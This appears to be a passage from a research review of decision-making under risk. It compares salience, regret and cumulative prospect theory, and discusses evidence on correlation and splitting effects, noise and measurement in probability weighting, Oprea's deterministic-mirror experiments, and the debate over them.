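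They also found that the appeal of a small chance of a gain depends on the overall size of the payoffs. Participants chose between a sure amount and a gamble with the same expected value, which paid either $20 less than the sure amount or considerably more. When the sure amount was $20, 20% of participants took a gamble with a 5% chance of $400 and otherwise nothing. When the sure amount was $2,100, 65% took a gamble with a 5% chance of $2,480 and otherwise $2,080. With its 1992 parameter estimates, CPT predicts a preference for the gamble in both cases. Salience theory predicts the change, because getting $20 less stands out much more when the sure amount is $20 than when it is $2,100.

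Because of the same feature, salience theory with d = 0.7 and t = 0.1 predicts that someone choosing between a 5% chance of $100 and various sure amounts would switch to the sure amount at about $3.60, far below the $14 that Tversky and Kahneman observed with such choices. Salience theory also cannot explain Birnbaum's results. Bordalo and colleagues show that, in their model, splitting a state has no effect and people who treat two gambles as independent never choose the dominated one.

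### Correlation effects or splitting effects

Regret theory and salience theory, the two theories here that compare options, are closely related despite their different psychology. Herweg and Müller (2021), in *A comparison of regret theory and salience theory for decisions under risk*, show that the original 1982 regret theory is a special case of salience theory, which is itself a special case of Loomes and Sugden's general regret theory of 1987. Lanzani (2023), in *Correlation Made Simple*, derives the whole class by relaxing only expected utility theory's transitivity axiom. Restoring transitivity removes correlation effects and leaves only expected utility theory, which cannot explain the Allais choices. Both theories therefore depend on evidence of correlation effects.

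Starmer and Sugden cast doubt on that evidence in 1993. One of their problems offered a choice between a 45% chance of 11 and a safer 55% chance of 7. If the two options never pay together, a table of the states needs two columns. If the safer option pays whenever the riskier one does, the table needs three, and the 7 appears in two of them. Regret theory predicts that the safer option will be more popular in the three-column table, but so does a simple splitting effect, in which a payoff gains weight from being listed twice, much as in TAX. When Starmer and Sugden controlled for the number of columns, the correlation effect became much weaker and was no longer statistically significant, although they thought the data still favoured it.

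Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, found the same flaw in experiments on salience. In the Allais problem with a common payoff of zero, the table has three columns when the options share states and four when they are independent. The extra column repeats the riskier option's high payoff and the safer option's zero, so event-splitting alone could make the riskier option more attractive.

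They tested this on 296 students in Beijing. About half saw tables with three or four columns, as in the earlier studies. The others always saw five columns with fixed probabilities, and only the position of the safer option's payoffs changed:

| Chance | 11% | 22% | 44% | 22% | 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riskier option | 125 | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safer option, shared states | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
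| Safer option, independent | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

With the usual tables, making the options independent greatly increased the number of Allais reversals in all three versions of the problem. With five columns, the effect was inconsistent. The share of students making the Allais choices, minus the share making the opposite pair, changed as follows:

| Version (high, middle and low payoffs) | Shared states | Independent |
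| --- | --- | --- |
| 125, 120, 0 | 16% | 27% |
| 95, 76, 5 | 11% | 9.5% |
| 145, 104, 22 | 16% | 3% |

Across the three versions, the average correlation effect was −1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The usual tables added another 34 points. The version closest to the one Bordalo and colleagues used shows an effect in the predicted direction, but it accounts for only 11 of the 46 points by which reversals rose with the usual tables.

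The shared-state figures are also a problem for regret and salience theories, which both imply that these figures should be zero. In response to behaviour in the shared-state Allais problem, Chew and Zhang developed a theory that keeps correlation effects but weakens the independence assumption that makes common payoffs cancel.

In 2022, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto reported correlation effects over a wider range of Allais problems. For some choices, they listed independent gambles separately instead of in a table of states, but Loewenfeld and Zheng point out that this display has a similar flaw. When the common payoff is zero, the separate display lists each payoff of the two gambles once, whereas the shared-state table repeats the riskier option's zero and the safer option's prize.

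A 2020 study of skewness by Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster also favoured salience theory. In one pair of gambles, the first pays 135 with a 64% chance and 60 otherwise, and the second pays 81 with a 64% chance and 156 otherwise. The two have the same average and variance, but the second gamble's high payoff is less likely. Salience theory predicts that more people will choose the second gamble when its 156 coincides with the first gamble's 60. For pairs of this kind, the study found a net shift of 13 percentage points in that direction among 192 participants.

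Loewenfeld and Zheng could not reproduce this. With the original displays, the share choosing the gamble with the rare high payoff fell from 56% to 42%. This also contradicts their simple account of splitting, which predicts a rise. When they held the columns constant, the shares were 53% and 51%. Two other teams reproduced the original shift and then ran controlled versions, in which Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster themselves found no consistent correlation effect and Ostermair found one in the opposite direction. The predicted effect is therefore missing from the controlled results, but splitting explains the uncontrolled results less well here than in the Allais problem.

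A correlation effect could still exist but be too weak to change a choice between quite different gambles. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025), in *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk*, therefore used pairs like Q and R above, which offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities. Even a slight aversion to regret should lead people to choose Q, which pays much more than R in one state and slightly less in the other two. Most participants preferred neither kind of gamble. A minority consistently leaned towards gambles like R, which pay more in two of the three states.

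The version of the study in Loewenfeld's thesis had about 900 participants, and this minority made up about 17% of those who saw the standard display. They stuck to their choice even when it meant taking a dominated gamble. No group behaved as regret or salience theory predicts. Telling people the outcome immediately after each choice, which should increase any fear of regret, made no difference.

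Salience theory has a partial defence against this last experiment. In 2012 Bordalo and colleagues assumed that people recognise when gambles only rearrange the same payoffs, and treat those gambles as equal. That assumption explains why most participants were indifferent, but not why a minority were not. This defence does not apply to the Allais experiment, where the two options offer different payoffs with different probabilities.

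## Whether noise or the method of measurement produces the weighting

Some critics of CPT think the inverse-S curve comes from noise in people's answers or from the way experimenters collect those answers. They offer three explanations that are easy to confuse. People may perceive probabilities imprecisely and lean towards a default, in which case the curve describes a real tendency but CPT is wrong about its cause. People may respond to probabilities correctly apart from random errors that look like a bias. Or the format of the task may create a pattern that would not appear if experimenters asked in another way.

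### Imprecise perception of probabilities

Someone who is unsure what to make of a stated probability may compromise between it and a default value. Models of this compromise often use log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at one half and stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Suppose 60% of the weight goes to the stated probability and 40% to a default of one half. The log odds of 0.01 are −4.60, and 0.6 × −4.60 = −2.76, or a probability of about 0.06. By the same calculation, the person treats 0.99 as about 0.94.

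A default of one half leaves a 50% chance unchanged, whereas CPT's curve lowers it. Moving the default to one third brings the two very close:

| Stated probability | Default of one half | Default of one third | CPT's 1992 curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Researchers therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts by the shape of the curve, but the perceptual account also predicts when the curve should change. If the default reflects the probabilities a person expects to encounter, the best compromise is closer to it when perception is noisier. So the perceptual account, unlike CPT, predicts that less certain people should have flatter curves and that the curve should move when expectations change.

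Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber tested the first prediction in 2023 by asking people how sure they were of their valuations. Those who reported more uncertainty responded less to differences in probability. Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin tested the second by changing which probabilities people expected, in work they revised in 2025. People's valuations became more sensitive to the probabilities they saw often.

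Stated uncertainty is the weaker evidence, because people can be unsure for other reasons. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, found that people often reported low confidence because the gamble might turn out badly or because they liked both options about equally. Low confidence went with stronger responses to changes in the terms of the problem when the choices involved risk, and with weaker responses only in similar tasks without risk.

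Imprecise perception can also inflate small probabilities without a default. Robson, Steiner and Kocourek (2024) model a decision maker who perceives a gamble through noisy signals, and show that it is optimal to sample unlikely events disproportionately often. In extended decision field theory, rare payoffs also get extra samples, but because of a lapse of attention. Robson and colleagues' model implies that attitudes to risk should shift with time pressure and experience.

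### Random error in valuations and choices

Random errors can bias average valuations. Suppose a person values every gamble at its expected value, except that one time in five the answer is a random number between $0 and $100. The average valuation of a 5% chance of $100 is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = $14, and that of a 95% chance is $86. For losses, the averages are −$14 and −$86. These averages show the fourfold pattern even though the person never distorts a probability. Pavlo Blavatskyy showed in 2007 that the pattern emerges whenever valuations are noisy and people keep them within the gamble's range of payoffs.

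But the person's median answers are still $5 and $95. Tversky and Kahneman reported medians, so occasional random answers cannot explain their results, although noise in every answer might.

Errors can also distort comparisons between two choices. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky offered people 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the sure amount. When they divided both probabilities by four, making the choice a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the chance of 4,000. Economists call this reversal, the second Allais problem, the common ratio effect. Expected utility theory rules it out, because dividing both probabilities by four also divides the expected utilities by four and leaves their order unchanged.

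But the division also shrinks the gap between the options. If everyone slightly prefers the safer option and makes errors of the same typical size in both problems, the errors reverse that preference more often in the second problem, where the gap is smaller. With a standard (logistic) error, if 80% choose the safer option in the first problem, only 59% do so in the second. When the errors are independent, 33% of people make the Allais pair of choices and 12% make the opposite pair, even though everyone's preferences obey expected utility theory.

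The effect of dividing the probabilities by four depends on where the error enters. If the error is in the utility of money rather than the final comparison, the division shrinks it along with everything else, and the choice shares stay the same. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, consider this the proper noisy version of expected utility theory, partly because error in the final comparison would allow people to choose dominated gambles. But people do occasionally choose plainly dominated gambles, so this is not a decisive reason to exclude that kind of error.

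McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues proposed in 2024 to replace the choices with valuations. One question might ask what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of $30, and another might ask what prize would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $30. The two answers are the same under expected utility theory, but about $17 and $26.50 under CPT with its 1992 estimates. Across a wide range of such questions, they found no systematic difference in the predicted direction, although individuals varied a great deal and their valuations helped predict their choices.

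Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that errors can distort valuations too. For example, someone whose utility is the square root of the payoff would, without error, answer $19.20 to both questions. If an error raises or lowers the gamble's utility by 0.5, with equal chances, the average answer to the first question rises only to $19.45. The average answer to the second rises to $23.20, because the error counts four times as much when the person converts utility back into dollars. This distortion would look like a common ratio effect, which McGranaghan and colleagues did not find. Errors could hide a real effect in the averages only if they inflated the first valuation more than the second. Counting how many people give a higher answer to the second question avoids the problem with averages, but it can mislead if a person's errors on the two questions are related.

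Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to keep using choices and to count a violation only when the majority switches from one option to the other. A fall from 80% to 59% in the share choosing the safer option would not qualify, but the fall from 80% to 35% that Kahneman and Tversky found does. Blavatskyy and colleagues reviewed 143 common ratio experiments, and the share choosing the safer option fell in 79% of them. The majority switched in the Allais direction, from the safer option to the riskier one, in 41% of the experiments and in the opposite direction in 7%.

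In McGranaghan and colleagues' own experiments, the common ratio effect and the opposite reversal each occurred 10% of the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the low rate of the common ratio effect partly to the choice of payoffs. They simulated a person who follows prospect theory, and only 383 of 3,645 combinations of payoffs and probabilities produced the effect. This explains why the effect was rare but not why the opposite reversal was just as common, since the simulated person never made that reversal.

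The majority rule can also go wrong when people's preferences differ. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer the safer option in both problems and one third prefer the riskier one in both. If the larger group chooses accurately in the first problem but at random in the second, the safer option's share drops from two thirds to one third. The majority choice switches even though nobody's preferences violate expected utility theory. McGranaghan and colleagues therefore treat any result that such a mixture could produce as compatible with the theory, and most of the 143 experiments meet this standard. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that the standard hardly ever rejects the theory. When they simulated choices from prospect theory with added noise, the standard rejected expected utility theory 3 times in 10,000, while the majority rule rejected it 9,727 times.

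O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, ask whether choices and valuations measure the same preferences. They assembled 323 earlier experiments that used both methods and 424 from McGranaghan and colleagues' work. In 70% to 80% of them, people appeared more cautious when choosing than when giving valuations. Yet noise and differences between people could account for the gap in 80% to 90% of the experiments.

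O'Donoghue and colleagues ran a sharper test by linking each person's choices to that person's valuations. Assuming normally distributed preferences and errors, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 data sets, but the differences had no consistent direction. People were more cautious in choices than in valuations when a sure amount was set against a gamble with two payoffs, but less cautious when the gamble had three. Choices were also about twice as variable as valuations. Echenique and Tserenjigmid favour choices because their test needs weaker assumptions about error, whereas O'Donoghue and colleagues find valuations more precise and recommend collecting both.

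### Deterministic mirrors and the dispute over them

If difficulty in valuing gambles causes the fourfold pattern, the pattern should also appear in tasks that are equally difficult but involve no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, showed people sets of 100 boxes, for example 10 containing $25 and 90 containing nothing. In the gamble, one box opened at random determined the payment. In its deterministic mirror, the payment was the average of all 100 boxes, which in this example is $2.50 for certain. Anyone who values this mirror at anything other than $2.50 is making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

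In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online completed 12 tasks with gambles and the same 12 with mirrors. In most tasks, they chose between the boxes and a list of sure amounts that rose in $1 steps. They overvalued mirrors with few winning boxes and undervalued those with many, and did the reverse for losses. The fourfold pattern was on average 97% as strong in mirrors as in gambles. People who showed stronger anomalies in one kind of task tended to show stronger ones in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed anomalies in gambles but not in mirrors.

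Oprea concludes that people avoid the effort of valuing gambles properly and use rough rules instead, so they respond too little to the numbers. Difficult arithmetic does not seem to be the obstacle, since using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. When 113 students did the tasks for five times the money, the fourfold pattern shrank in both gambles and mirrors, and it was 82% as strong in mirrors.

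Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalysed the data in 2025. Simonsohn reports on the research blog Data Colada that 75% of participants made at least one error in the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median valuation of mirrors matched expected value, and the median valuation of gambles followed prospect theory. Across the whole sample, 21% of participants gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Simonsohn argues that careless answers tend towards the middle of the list, as with the person who answers at random one time in five. Someone who is careless in both tasks will show the fourfold pattern in both, which would also explain the correlation.

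Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that this result depends on using medians. Among the same 25%, mean valuations of mirrors still show the fourfold pattern, and the correlation is about as strong as before. About three quarters of the departures from expected value are in the direction prospect theory predicts. But random answers spread evenly between $0 and $25 would exceed the $2.50 value of a 10% mirror 90% of the time, and the $6.25 value of a 25% mirror 75% of the time. The direction of the errors therefore cannot show whether participants followed a systematic rule of thumb or answered carelessly.

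Oprea has better evidence that most participants did not simply mistake mirrors for gambles. The questions were meant as training, and people had to correct any wrong answer before moving on. The error rate for mirrors fell by more than half between the first question and the last. People who made more errors in training departed further from expected value in both mirrors and gambles, whereas mistaking mirrors for gambles should distort only their valuations of mirrors.

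Carelessness fits both of these facts. Oprea regards it as a response to complexity and Simonsohn as measurement error, so they disagree partly about what to call it. Both accept that it can look like probability weighting and that experimenters have given it too little attention. They also disagree about how common it was in earlier studies, and the rates of incoherent answers suggest that it was considerably less common there than in Oprea's.

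Choices between two options can avoid this problem, because random answers then pull the share choosing each option towards 50%, whereas in a list they pull the average answer towards the middle. According to Data Colada, George Wu found in such an experiment that people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones, but he found no such difference with the corresponding mirrors. Even so, only about half took the gamble with a 10% chance. But Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices over mirrors and gambles were nearly identical.

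The 2026 experiments by Bernheim and colleagues are much larger, with more than 4,000 participants. In the main experiment, the researchers checked participants' understanding of every task, and in other conditions they emphasised that the risk-free tasks involved no risk. Among participants who were not confused, caution over small stakes and the common ratio effect remained strong in gambles but weakened sharply in the risk-free tasks. This is good evidence that confusion can produce much of the match between risky and riskless choices, although it concerns these two patterns, not the fourfold pattern.

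Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can show the same pattern when no risk is involved, but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the pattern was rational or confined to risk. In 1979 they compared how people respond to money with how they perceive brightness and temperature, and wrote that departures from expected utility must lead to unacceptable consequences. Complexity could therefore be a cause of probability weighting rather than an alternative to it.

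Wakker also points out that Oprea uses "preference" only for rankings that reflect a person's real interests. On that reading, Oprea concludes that policymakers should not treat the overvaluation of small chances as something people truly want. That conclusion is compatible with CPT as a description of behaviour. This defence of CPT is weaker if the size of the pattern depends on how experimenters ask their questions, because a description of behaviour then has to include the method of asking.

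### Response format, the set of gambles and experience

The method seems to matter. Oprea found that replacing the list of choices with a request to state a value changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. In *Choice lists and standard patterns of risk-taking*, Bouchouicha, Wu and Vieider presented the choices from such lists one at a time. The fourfold pattern was clear in the lists but weaker in the separate choices. According to O'Donoghue and colleagues, Bouchouicha, Oprea, Vieider and Wu proposed in a 2026 follow-up that preferences stay the same, but noise in how people perceive value has different effects when a choice stands alone and when it belongs to a list.

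Fitted curves also depend on which gambles people see. In 2015 Stewart, Reimers and Harris changed the range of payoffs and probabilities in an experiment and obtained weighting curves of different shapes. Alempaki and colleagues later reproduced the shift but interpreted it differently. The surrounding gambles may change how people respond to probabilities, as Frydman and Jin's results suggest. But a new set of gambles also changes which choices are close enough for errors to affect, and this can alter a fitted curve even if preferences stay the same.

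All of these experiments present the probabilities in words, numbers or pictures. When people instead learn them by sampling outcomes, several studies since 2004 have found that rare outcomes have too little influence, the opposite of the usual pattern. Part of the reason is that small samples often miss rare outcomes. Someone who draws ten times from a gamble with a 5% chance of a prize has a 60% chance of never seeing the prize, and may ignore it without distorting any probability. Aydogan and Gao found in 2020 that sampling weakened the usual curve without reversing it.
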